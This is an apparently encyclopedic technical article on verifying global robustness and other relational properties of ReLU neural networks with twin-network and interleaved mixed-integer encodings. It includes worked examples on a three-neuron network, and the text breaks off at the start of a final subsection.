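# Twin-network and interleaved mixed-integer encodings for verifying relational properties of neural networks

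## Pairs of runs, ReLU networks and mixed-integer programs

A twin-network encoding is a set of equations and inequalities that describes two copies of one neural network, each with its own input. An optimisation solver can use it to answer questions about pairs of runs, such as how far apart two outputs can be when their inputs are nearly the same. These questions belong to neural network verification, which proves statements about a network for every input in a set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. A statement about two or more runs of a network is called a *relational property*.

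In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) simulated a car that follows another car and judges the gap with a camera. A five-layer network estimates the distance from a colour image of 24 by 48 pixels, and a controller sets the car's acceleration from that estimate and the car's speed. Noise or an attacker may alter every pixel slightly. Wang and colleagues computed a bound, valid for every image, on how far the distance estimate can move if no pixel changes by more than 2/255 of its range. This bound gives an error margin for the controller, and they used it to prove the simulated car safe.

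### One image, or every pair of images

*Local robustness* at a fixed input, such as an image, requires that no input within distance δ of it changes the output by more than ε or, for a classifier, changes the class. The verifier can compute the output on the fixed input beforehand, so a violation consists of one further input.

This does not help the car much. The camera in the simulation delivers a new image every 100 milliseconds, and Wang and colleagues note that local verification is too slow to run on each one in most practical systems. A proof that no collision will happen in the next three seconds also has to cover images that the camera has not yet taken. People often check local robustness around every image in a test set instead. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that they do so because verifiers for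 the whole input domain do not scale to networks as large as those local verifiers can handle. They also concede that checking a test set guarantees nothing about unseen inputs.

*Global robustness* drops the fixed image. A network is globally robust on an input domain X, for an input bound δ and an output bound ε, when the following holds:

for all x⁽⁰⁾ and x̂⁽⁰⁾ in X: if ‖x̂⁽⁰⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾‖∞ ≤ δ, then |x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x⁽ⁿ⁾| ≤ ε.

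Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the first input, x⁽ⁿ⁾ is the network's output for it after n layers, and hats mark the same quantities for the second input. The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any coordinate, which for images is the largest change in any pixel. Usually δ is given and the engineer wants the smallest ε that makes the statement true. This ε is the largest output difference over all input pairs at most δ apart, so finding it is a maximisation problem.

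In formal verification, a *hyperproperty* is a property that relates several executions of a system. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define hyperproperties of neural networks using two sets, one containing the tuples of inputs to compare and the other containing the permitted combinations of those inputs with their outputs. For global robustness, the tuples are pairs of inputs at most δ apart, and the permitted outputs are at most ε apart. Other choices of the two sets give monotonicity (raising one input never raises a given output) or dependency fairness, under which people who differ only in a sensitive attribute receive the same class. The fairness property compares as many runs as the attribute has values. Definitions of global robustness for classifiers need an allowance near the boundary between classes. Without it,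 every close pair of inputs would have to receive the same class, and only a constant classifier would pass, because small steps connect any image to any other.

### The network as arithmetic

A feed-forward network passes numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights and adds the products and a constant to get its *pre-activation* y. It then applies a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU's output is the *post-activation* x = max(y, 0). A ReLU's *activation state* is on when y is positive and off otherwise.

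Wang and colleagues illustrate their method on a network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, p and q, each between −1 and 1, and three ReLUs:

y₁ = p + 0.5q,  y₂ = −0.5p + q,  y₃ = x₁ − x₂,  with output x₃ = max(y₃, 0).

For p = q = 0.6 the pre-activations are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, and the output is 0.6. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5 the output is 0.8. Each input differs by 0.1 between the two runs and the output differs by 0.2, the largest difference for any pair in the domain at δ = 0.1. In a local analysis around p = q = 0 with the same δ, the output stays between 0 and 0.125, so checking only that point would underestimate the worst case by more than a third.

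All three neurons are on at both points of the worst pair, and while they stay on, the network computes the linear function 1.5p − 0.5q. Each combination of activation states has its own linear function. Three neurons allow at most eight combinations and n neurons allow at most 2ⁿ, and this exponential growth makes exact verification difficult.

### One ReLU, one binary variable

A *linear program* is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equalities and inequalities, and efficient algorithms exist for solving it. It can express a weighted sum directly, but not the ReLU function max(y, 0), whose slope changes at y = 0. A *mixed-integer linear program*, or MILP, also allows variables restricted to integers. A *binary variable*, which must be 0 or 1, can then select which of the ReLU's two linear pieces applies.

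Suppose some earlier calculation has shown that a neuron's pre-activation always lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive. The encoding needs one binary variable a and four inequalities:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ y,  x ≤ U·a,  x ≤ y − L(1 − a),  with a = 0 or a = 1.

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes x ≤ 0, which together with the first gives x = 0. The second then requires y ≤ 0, and the fourth becomes x ≤ y − L, which always holds because y ≥ L. This is the neuron's off state. When a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes x ≤ y, which together with the second gives x = y. The first then requires y ≥ 0, and the third becomes x ≤ U, which always holds. This is the on state. At y = 0, a can take either value, and x is 0 in both cases. The inequalities therefore admit exactly the points of the ReLU.

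Optimisation researchers call this a *big-M* encoding, after the large constant M that traditionally switches an inequality off. Here −L and U serve as the constants. Big-M encodings of single ReLU networks date from 2017. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used one constant M per neuron in place of both −L and U, and found good values for it by propagating the input ranges through the network. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, also used a single binary variable per neuron, but set it to 1 when the neuron is off. The version with a separate L and U comes from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

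Tjeng and colleagues found that the separate bounds greatly reduced verification time on a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their verifier averaged 3.52 seconds per image with L and U. With one symmetric constant per neuron it averaged 4,598 seconds, most of it spent computing the bounds. The same four inequalities are still in use. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a 2025 verifier that checks the neighbourhoods of several images together, on the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues.

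### The triangle, and how a solver closes it

The reason loose constants hurt lies in how solvers work. A solver first ignores the requirement that a be a whole number and lets it take any value from 0 to 1. This step is the *linear relaxation*, and it leaves an ordinary linear program. The third inequality now says a ≥ x/U, and the fourth says a ≤ 1 + (x − y)/L. Some value of a satisfies both exactly when

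x ≤ U(y − L)/(U − L).

Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ y, this line encloses a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). The true ReLU follows the two lower sides, and the relaxation also allows every other point in the triangle. The error is greatest at y = 0, where the true neuron outputs 0 and the relaxed one may output up to −LU/(U − L). This maximum is about 0.99 for a neuron with L = −1 and U = 100, and 50 if a symmetric constant of 100 sets the bounds to L = −100 and U = 100.

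*Branch and bound* removes the error step by step. The textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* describes it as the most widely used algorithm for mixed-integer programs. For example, suppose we want to find the maximum of y₃ in the small network above. The pre-activations y₁ and y₂ both range from −1.5 to 1.5, so each neuron's triangle has L = −1.5 and U = 1.5.

The solver starts with the relaxation, whose best solution is at p = 1 and q = 0.5. There the real neuron has x₁ = 1.25, but the triangle allows x₁ = 1.375, with a₁ = 11/12, so the relaxed maximum of y₃ is 1.375. No run of the network produces this value, but it is a valid upper bound on the true maximum because the relaxation contains every real run. Running the network on the same input gives y₃ = 1.25, which is therefore a lower bound.

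Next the solver splits the problem on a₁, the variable with a fractional value. With a₁ = 0, the first neuron is off and y₃ cannot exceed 0. The solver discards this half because it already has a solution with value 1.25. With a₁ = 1, the relaxed maximum is 1.25, and a real input attains it. The upper and lower bounds now agree, so 1.25 is the true maximum. The solver examined two subproblems, while enumerating all states of the first two neurons would have required four.

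On larger problems, repeated splitting builds a tree, and the solver drops any branch whose upper bound is no better than the best actual solution found so far, called the *incumbent*. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, so all known general algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. However, a verifier can often stop long before the search finishes. According to *MIP Logging*, a documentation page for the commercial solver Gurobi, the true optimum always lies between the incumbent and the current bound, and the relative distance between them is the *gap*. When the program maximises the output difference, an upper bound at or below ε proves global robustness, and a single pair with a difference above ε refutes it, even if the gap is still large.

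The triangle is the tightest convex region for a neuron if nothing is known about y except L and U. But y is a sum of several inputs, each with its own range. In the small network, take p = 1 and q = −1. Then y₁ = 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5, while the triangle allows anything up to 1. The tightest convex description in terms of p and q would allow only 0.5 at this point, because it is a corner of the input domain. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) attribute the weakness to the big-M encoding, which takes account of the inputs only through the two constants, and cite an example in which its relaxation is arbitrarily bad. Tighter encodings add extra variables for every input of every neuron, and researchers have found that they often perform worse than expected. Even combining the tightest convex descriptions of the individual neurons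 would not give the tightest convex description of the network.

### Unstable neurons

If U ≤ 0, the neuron is always off, and the encoding sets x = 0. If L ≥ 0, it is always on, and the encoding sets x = y. Only an *unstable neuron*, whose bounds allow both states, needs the four inequalities and the binary variable. The worst-case search time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

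Computing tight bounds before the main search therefore saves time. Interval arithmetic is the fastest method. It sets each of the neuron's inputs to its most extreme value separately, which gives y₁ the range from −1.5 to 1.5. Solving a small linear program for each bound is slower but gives tighter bounds. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and use linear programs only for neurons that intervals cannot prove stable. Two of their MNIST classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained differently. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.52 seconds; the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Having few unstable neurons also let them verify a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs around individual images.

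The number of binary variables depends largely on the size of the input region, which also separates local from global questions. In the small network, take the neighbourhood of p = 0.8 and q = −0.5 with δ = 0.1. There y₁ stays between 0.4 and 0.7 and y₂ between −1.05 and −0.75, so the first neuron is always on, the second always off, and the third always on, and the local problem needs no binary variables. Over the whole domain all three neurons are unstable, which makes six for a pair of runs. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of region size on real networks. When they computed the bounds over the full input domain instead of the neighbourhood of each image, the mean time for the main search rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, although the question was still local.

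### Sound and complete

A verification method is *sound* if it never certifies a property that fails. It is *complete*, or exact, if it decides every instance or returns the true worst case, given enough time. Boetius and Leue define the terms slightly differently. For them, a sound verifier reports that a property holds if and only if it does, and a complete verifier always terminates.

The linear relaxation alone is sound but incomplete. For the small network it gives an upper bound of 1.375 on y₃, which certifies that y₃ never exceeds 1.4 but not that it never exceeds 1.3, although this is also true. Branch and bound proves both. Sampling inputs can find a violation, but it cannot certify that none exists, because the largest value found is only a lower bound on the worst case.

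How much an incomplete method loses depends on the network. Tjeng and colleagues tested several incomplete methods on small MNIST networks, comparing the distance each one certified with the size of the smallest change to an image that flips its class. The best certified distance was less than half the true one, so a network that withstands changes of 0.1 per pixel would be certified for less than 0.05. A complete method avoids this loss if it finishes. Under a time limit it also leaves some questions open, but a longer limit lets it answer more.

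## The basic encoding: two copies joined only at the input and the output

In a program for one run, the network's input is an unknown that determines every other value. The simplest way to handle two runs is to write all the equations and inequalities twice, with separate variables for each run, and add constraints that keep the two inputs close. Wang and colleagues call this the *basic twin-network encoding*, or BTNE. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that most methods for relational properties still copy the network and then maximise the difference between the outputs.

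### The whole program

Let W⁽ⁱ⁾ and b⁽ⁱ⁾ be the weights and constants of layer i, and let L and U be bounds on a neuron's pre-activation that hold for every input in the domain X. The program is then:

maximise x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x⁽ⁿ⁾, subject to

- for every neuron of the first copy: y⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, x ≥ 0, x ≥ y, x ≤ U·a, x ≤ y − L(1 − a), a = 0 or 1;
- for every neuron of the second copy: ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾x̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, x̂ ≥ 0, x̂ ≥ ŷ, x̂ ≤ U·â, x̂ ≤ ŷ − L(1 − â), â = 0 or 1;
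- for the inputs: x⁽⁰⁾ and x̂⁽⁰⁾ in X, and −δ ≤ x̂⁽⁰⁾ − x⁽⁰⁾ ≤ δ in every coordinate.

A stable neuron still needs only one linear equation. For the small network with inputs p and q, each copy has eleven variables, three equations and twelve inequalities. The variables are the two inputs, plus y, x and a for each of the three neurons. Four more inequalities keep p̂ − p and q̂ − q between −0.1 and 0.1, and no other constraint contains variables from both copies.

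The definition of global robustness uses the absolute difference |x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x⁽ⁿ⁾|, which a linear objective cannot express. The solver therefore runs twice, once to maximise x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − x⁽ⁿ⁾ and once to minimise it, and the larger of the two absolute values is the maximum absolute difference. A network with several outputs needs two runs per output.

For global robustness, the minimisation is redundant. If a pair of inputs satisfies the constraints, so does the same pair in the opposite order, and its output difference has the opposite sign, so the minimum is always minus the maximum. This argument fails when the constraints treat the copies differently, as they do for monotonicity, where one particular input must be the larger. It also fails inside the smaller problems that Fukuda and colleagues create by fixing the sign of a neuron's difference, and they compute both the minimum and the maximum.

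### Why the optimum is the smallest valid ε

Any two runs of the network on inputs in X at most δ apart give a feasible point of the program. Each variable takes its value from the corresponding run, and each binary variable equals 1 exactly when its neuron is on. These values satisfy all the constraints, so the program's maximum is at least as large as the output difference between any two such runs.

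Second, every solution of the program describes two real runs of the network. In the first copy, the equations determine the first layer's pre-activations from the input. Since a is 0 or 1, the four inequalities force x = max(y, 0), so the post-activations are also the true ones. These determine the next layer, and so on up to the output. The same holds for the second copy. The objective value of any solution is therefore a difference that the network actually produces.

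Third, let ε* be the maximum. The outputs of every real pair differ by at most ε*, so the network is globally robust for ε* and any larger value. For any smaller ε, the maximising pair is a counterexample, so ε* is the smallest valid bound. For the small network with δ = 0.1, it is 0.2, as before.

The first step requires L and U to be valid bounds. If they are valid but wide, the program stays exact and only takes longer to solve. Bounds that are too narrow exclude some real runs, so the solver could return an ε that a real pair exceeds. The second step requires the binary variables to be whole numbers, which the linear relaxation does not enforce.

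### Two copies in Reluplex

The idea of placing two copies side by side to check global robustness goes back to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula, here one built from linear arithmetic and ReLUs. It extends the simplex method for linear programs by letting a neuron's x temporarily differ from max(y, 0) during the search and repairing such violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into an on case and an off case only after repairing that neuron five times, so many neurons are never split.

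A solver of this kind returns yes or no and does not maximise anything. In a follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the query as the two copies, the constraint that their inputs are at most δ apart, and the negation of the property, which requires some output to differ by at least ε. If no values satisfy the query, the network is globally robust for that δ and ε. Otherwise, the satisfying values include two inputs that violate the property. Finding the smallest ε takes repeated queries. If each query halves an interval that starts 1.5 wide, ten queries locate ε to within about 0.0015.

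Reluplex did well on properties of single runs. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. But they could prove global robustness only for small networks. The follow-up paper reports a limit of a few dozen neurons, compared with several hundred for local robustness.

Katz and colleagues gave two reasons why the two-copy encoding is hard to verify over a wide domain. It has twice as many ReLUs, and Reluplex was fast because it could prove many neurons stable along the way, which a wide domain prevents. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. As a compromise for the time being, the follow-up recommended fixing one input and bounding how far the outputs can move around it. This needs only one copy, but it gives no guarantee for inputs that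 nobody has chosen to check.

### Counting the joint states

Both copies range over the same domain, so a neuron that is unstable in one is unstable in the other. A network with n unstable neurons therefore needs 2n binary variables, which allow up to 4ⁿ joint states, compared with 2ⁿ for one copy. With 64 unstable neurons, the maximum rises from about 10¹⁹ to about 10³⁸. Wang and colleagues found that neither Reluplex nor the mixed-integer program finished within 24 hours on a network with 64 hidden neurons.

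These numbers are upper limits, and many of the states cannot occur. In the small network, the third neuron can be on only if the first one is, and only five of the eight states are possible for a single run. That leaves 25 joint states out of 64. The link between the inputs rules out none of these, because all five regions of the input domain meet at p = q = 0, and near that point two inputs less than 0.1 apart can lie in any two of them.

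A tighter relaxation lets branch and bound skip more of the remaining states, but the relaxation is loose when the two copies are joined only at the input and the output.

### What the relaxation loses on one neuron

The first neuron of the small network computes y = p + 0.5q. Over the whole domain, y and ŷ both range from −1.5 to 1.5. If p and q each change by at most δ = 0.1, then y changes by at most 0.15. The relaxed program still enforces this bound, because ŷ − y is a linear expression in the inputs. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so in any real pair of runs x̂ and x also differ by at most 0.15.

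The relaxation replaces each ReLU with its triangle. For the second copy, the upper edge of the triangle is

x̂ ≤ 1.5(ŷ + 1.5)/3 = (ŷ + 1.5)/2.

At y = 0 and ŷ = 0.15, the first copy can take the lowest point of its triangle, x = 0, while the second takes its highest point, x̂ = 1.65/2 = 0.825, with â = 0.55. The post-activations differ by 0.825, which is 5.5 times the true maximum. No other choice of y and ŷ gives a larger difference. Increasing both by the same amount raises the limit on x̂ by half that amount but raises the smallest possible x by the full amount. Decreasing both lowers the limit on x̂ while x stays at 0.

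Most of this error remains even without a perturbation. With δ = 0, both copies receive the same input, but y = ŷ = 0 still allows x = 0 and x̂ = 0.75, so the relaxed program cannot prove even that two copies of a network give the same output on the same input. Making δ smaller hardly helps, because the triangle's height depends on L and U, which cover the whole domain. The error is much smaller for local robustness. Around the fixed input p = q = 0, the same neuron's pre-activation stays between −0.15 and 0.15, so the triangle's largest error is 0.075.

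The loss carries over to later layers. In the full small network, let the first copy's input be (0.6, 0.35) and the second copy's (0.7, 0.35). The real outputs are 0.725 and 0.875. With all pre-activation bounds at −1.5 and 1.5, the relaxation allows outputs of 0 and 1.34. This difference of 1.34 is the relaxed maximum, while the true maximum is 0.2. With δ = 0, the relaxed maximum is still 1.31.

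### Branching has to recover the loss

For a single neuron, splitting on â is enough to tighten the upper bound on the difference x̂ − x to 0.15. With â = 0, the second copy's neuron is off, so x̂ = 0 and the difference cannot be positive. With â = 1, x̂ equals ŷ. Since x ≥ y and y ≥ ŷ − 0.15, the difference is at most 0.15. Splitting on a instead does not improve this bound, because with a = 0 the first copy has x = 0 and y ≤ 0, but x̂ can still reach 0.825. Proving the lower bound of −0.15 requires splitting on a.

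The relaxation becomes a problem when there are many neurons. Consider an output that adds up 20 such neurons, each with its own inputs. The true maximum difference is 20 × 0.15 = 3, but the relaxation gives 16.5. Suppose the solver has already found a pair of runs with difference 3 and must prove that no pair has a larger difference. In each subproblem, a neuron with â = 0 contributes 0 to the bound, one with â = 1 contributes 0.15, and one still unsplit contributes 0.825. The solver can discard a subproblem only when these contributions add up to 3 or less. Four unsplit neurons already contribute 3.3, so at most three can remain unsplit. Every branch of the tree is therefore at least 17 splits deep, and plain branch and bound ends with at least 2¹⁷ = 131,072 subproblems.

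A solver could avoid this search by treating the 20 neurons one at a time, because nothing connects them. In a real network, neurons share inputs and their outputs mix in the next layer, so a solver usually cannot treat them separately. The search here only re-establishes, for each neuron, that the ReLU does not enlarge a difference, which is clear from the start. A linear constraint on the difference itself would cap it at 0.15 with no branching.

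### Giving the pair to a standard verifier

Most neural network verifiers expect one network, one box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A user can check a property that relates two runs by building a larger network that performs both. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, did this with Marabou, a verifier that includes the earlier Reluplex. They borrowed *self-composition*, the technique of combining a program with a copy of itself to relate two executions, from software verification.

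Their property requires that whenever the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold, it assigns every nearby input the same class. Confidence comes from the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. Marabou could not handle softmax, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with a piecewise linear over-approximation and proved the resulting analysis sound. The analysis is not complete, because the approximation also allows outputs that the real softmax never produces.

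Boetius and Leue give a general recipe that uses two small auxiliary networks. Nobody trains these networks; the user sets their weights by hand so that they compute the property exactly. For global robustness they work as follows:

1. The input network takes a point x in X and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −δ and δ. It returns the pair consisting of x and x + τ, after clipping x + τ to the limits of X.
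2. Two copies of the network under test process the two points.
3. The output network computes ε minus the largest absolute difference between matching outputs.

The composed network returns a negative number exactly when the pair violates the property, so a standard verifier only has to show that its output is never negative. This covers every pair of close inputs, because τ can be any permitted difference. Clipping the second point to X never moves it further from x, because x is in X. In the small network, x = (0.6, 0.6) and τ = (0.1, −0.1) give outputs of 0.6 and 0.8. The composed network returns 0 for ε = 0.2 and −0.05 for ε = 0.15, so this pair violates the property for ε = 0.15.

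Clipping takes a minimum and a maximum, each of which needs one ReLU per input coordinate. The car's camera image has 24 by 48 pixels in three colours, so clipping it adds 6,912 ReLUs. The mixed-integer program encodes the same link with linear inequalities and no extra binary variables.

The recipe lets existing tools be applied to many relational properties, including ones that have no specialised verifier, but it does not make those properties easy to verify. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work and wrote that specialised techniques such as interleaved encodings remain necessary. The composed network still contains two copies joined only at the input and the output, and a verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately gets the same 0.825.

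Merging the copies into one file also loses the fact that they are identical, so the verifier cannot reuse one copy's bounds for the other, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. VNN-LIB is the common language for stating verification problems. Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input and one output, so users merged copies by hand. Version 2.0 lets a query declare a second network equal to the first, and Roy and colleagues name global robustness as a use for this.

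Support is recent. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification, and that the tools fell back to version 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not recognise. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

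Sharing the bounds L and U between the two copies avoids computing them twice, but it does not tighten the relaxation. The one-neuron calculation already shares them and still allows a difference of 0.825.

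## Difference variables: joining the copies neuron by neuron

The one-neuron calculation gave 0.825 because the relaxed program had no constraint on how far x̂ could move from x. Wang and colleagues supply one by giving every hidden neuron two more variables:

Δy = ŷ − y and Δx = x̂ − x.

These *difference variables* join the copies at every neuron. Wang and colleagues call this encoding the *interleaving twin-network encoding* (ITNE) and the variables *distance variables*. Fukuda and colleagues call the variables *relational neurons* and subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

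A difference passes through a layer in two steps. The first is the weighted sum. Both copies use the same weights and the same constants, so subtracting one copy's equation from the other's leaves

Δy⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ Δx⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾.

The constants cancel, so in the small network, with Δp = p̂ − p and Δq = q̂ − q, we get Δy₁ = Δp + 0.5Δq and Δy₂ = −0.5Δp + Δq. This step is linear and exact, and all the difficulty lies in the second step, the ReLU.

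### A ReLU applied to a pair of runs

The difference after the ReLU is

Δx = max(y + Δy, 0) − max(y, 0).

It depends on y as well as on Δy. A neuron far above zero passes the whole difference on, and one far below zero passes on nothing. The four activation pairs cover every case:

| First copy / second copy | Δx | Where Δx lies |
|---|---|---|
| on / on | Δy | equal to Δy |
| on / off | −y | between Δy and 0 |
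| off / on | ŷ = y + Δy | between 0 and Δy |
| off / off | 0 | equal to 0 |

In the two mixed rows, Δx lies between 0 and Δy. In the on/off case, x = y and x̂ = 0, so Δx = −y < 0. The second copy is off, so y + Δy ≤ 0, which gives Δx = −y ≥ Δy. For example, if y = 0.1 and Δy = −0.15, the second copy's neuron is off and Δx = −0.1. In the off/on case, x = 0 and x̂ = y + Δy > 0, so Δx = y + Δy, which is at most Δy because y ≤ 0.

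In all four cases Δx lies between 0 and Δy, so a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference. If y can be any number, every value between 0 and Δy is possible. For example, Δy = 0.15 gives Δx = 0.05 when y = −0.1 in the first copy and ŷ = 0.05 in the second. In a plot of Δx against Δy, the possible points fill two triangles that touch at the origin, one to the upper right and one to the lower left, both between the horizontal axis and the diagonal Δx = Δy.

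### Two lines around two triangles

A linear program can only describe convex regions, and the two triangles together are not convex, so they have to be enclosed in a larger convex region. Suppose earlier calculations have bounded Δy. Let l be the smaller of 0 and the lower bound, and let u be the larger of 0 and the upper bound.

The upper edge of the region is max(0, Δy). It runs along the horizontal axis from l to 0 and then up the diagonal to the point (u, u). This edge bends upwards, so the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) lies on or above it everywhere. The lower edge, min(0, Δy), bends the other way, and the straight line from (l, l) to (u, 0) lies on or below it. Written out, the two lines are

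l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

At Δy = l the inequalities read l ≤ Δx ≤ 0, and at Δy = u they read 0 ≤ Δx ≤ u. Between these ends they enclose a trapezoid whose four corners all lie in the two triangles. Any convex region that contains the triangles must therefore contain the whole trapezoid, so no tighter convex bound exists in terms of Δy and Δx alone. A verifier can get a tighter bound by also using information about y.

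If the range of Δy does not cross zero, then l = 0 or u = 0 and the lines coincide with the edges of a single triangle, which is why some verifiers split problems on the sign of Δy. If l and u are both 0, the fractions are undefined and the program sets Δx = 0.

For a range of ±0.15, the inequalities become

(Δy − 0.15)/2 ≤ Δx ≤ (Δy + 0.15)/2.

The error is largest at Δy = 0, where the relaxation allows Δx to be anything from −0.075 to 0.075 although the true difference is 0. This largest error depends on the range of Δy, which shrinks as δ does, whereas the largest error of the ordinary ReLU triangle depends on the range of y, which covers the whole domain.

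The two lines are older than the interleaved encoding. Paulsen and Wang (2020) proved them sound in *NeuroDiff* for a related problem, bounding the difference between a network and a compressed version of it on the same input. NeuroDiff's predecessor, ReluDiff, used the constant bounds l ≤ Δx ≤ u. For a symmetric range, each sloping line halves the area between the horizontal axis and the constant bound it replaces. More importantly, the lines keep Δx tied to Δy, and through Δy to the inputs.

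Paulsen and Wang also tightened the bounds for neurons that are always on in one of the two networks. If the first is always on, then x = y and Δx = max(−y, Δy), so Δx is never below Δy. If y is also known to be at least 0.1, a fall of 0.15 before the ReLU must produce a fall of at least 0.1 after it, whereas the general upper line does not require any fall. When both copies come from one network and share a domain, a neuron is stable in both or in neither, so these cases first arise during branch and bound, when the solver has set a = 1 and left â open.

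### The single neuron again

For the first neuron of the small network, Δy lies between −0.15 and 0.15 at δ = 0.1. The new upper line requires Δx ≤ (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. This lowers the relaxed maximum from 0.825 to the true maximum, 0.15, without the solver splitting on any binary variable.

For the sum of 20 such neurons, plain branch and bound on the basic program needed at least 131,072 subproblems. With the difference constraints, each neuron contributes at most 0.15, so the first relaxation gives a bound of 20 × 0.15 = 3. The solver can stop once it finds a pair of runs that attains 3.

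The change is just as clear at δ = 0, where both copies receive the same input. Then Δy = 0 in the first layer, so Δx = 0 and Δy = 0 in the second layer, and so on to the output. The relaxed interleaved program therefore proves that the two outputs are equal, whereas the relaxed basic program for the small network allowed them to differ by 1.31.

### Which constraints do the work

Adding the difference variables Δy = ŷ − y and Δx = x̂ − x for every neuron does not by itself change the exact optimum of the basic program or the optimum of its relaxation. These equations determine the new variables, so each solution of the basic program extends to exactly one solution of the enlarged program, and deleting the new variables recovers the original solution. This holds whether or not the binary variables must be integers. For the single neuron, the enlarged relaxation still allows Δx = 0.825. Adding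 Δy = WΔx for each layer does not help either, because that equation already follows from the two copies' own equations.

For a single neuron, the range −0.15 ≤ Δy ≤ 0.15 adds nothing by itself, because the constraints on the inputs already imply it, even in the relaxed program. The two lines add the missing information about how Δx depends on Δy. Like any constraints that tighten a relaxation, they must hold for every real pair of runs and exclude some points that the relaxation allows, and they do both.

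The ranges start to matter in the second layer, where the lines need values for l and u. Subtracting the two copies' separate ranges gives bounds so wide that the lines are nearly useless. For example, if y lies between −1.5 and 1.5 in both copies, subtraction gives Δy a range of −3 to 3, however small δ is. Paulsen and Wang illustrate the error with the function 3x − x for x between −1 and 1. Bounding 3x and x separately and subtracting gives a range of −4 to 4, but the true range is −2 to 2 because both terms contain the same x. The verifier therefore has to compute the range of Δy₂ from the first layer's differences, the range of Δy₃ from the second layer's, and so on.

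The same requirement appears in methods that use no mixed-integer program. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) describe the two copies and their difference with *zonotopes*. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown between −1 and 1. All three zonotopes must use the same unknowns. Athavale and colleagues note that otherwise the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the bound from subtracting the two copies.

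Paulsen and Wang give a worked example that shows how much each step contributes. They compare a network with two inputs between −2 and 2 and two hidden layers of two neurons each against a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers. Bounding each network separately and then subtracting puts the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. Bounding the difference layer by layer, with constant bounds at each ReLU, narrows this to −3.11 to 2.56. Using the sloping lines instead gives −1.97 to 1.42. Giving the difference at one hidden neuron its own symbol, so that its errors partly cancel later, gives −1.65 to 1.18. Working layer by layer therefore shrinks the range to less than a seventh, and the other two steps together halve what remains. The proportions will vary because this network was built to illustrate the method, but the order of importance agrees with the argument above.

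"Interleaved" therefore refers to both the constraints that connect the copies at each hidden neuron and the order of the preliminary calculations, in which the verifier bounds a layer in both copies, and the differences between them, before moving to the next layer. It does not refer to the order in which a solver stores or branches on variables. Listing y₁, ŷ₁, y₂, ŷ₂ alternately in the input file gives the same set of solutions and the same relaxation as listing one copy after the other.

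Difference bounds help most when the property is about an output difference. A bound of 0.2 on the change in every class score guarantees a stable classification only where the winning class leads by more than 0.4, since the winner can lose 0.2 while a rival gains 0.2. That lead depends on the outputs of the first run, which the difference variables do not describe. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) found this limit in practice in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. Their layer-by-layer difference bounds sped up proofs that two networks give nearly equal outputs, but did not help to prove that the two always choose the same class. They argue that this limit applies to difference reasoning with any kind of bound.

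### The three-ReLU network in full

Wang and colleagues use the small network, whose neurons compute the following, to compare the two encodings at δ = 0.1:

y₁ = p + 0.5q,  y₂ = −0.5p + q,  y₃ = x₁ − x₂,  x₃ = max(y₃, 0).

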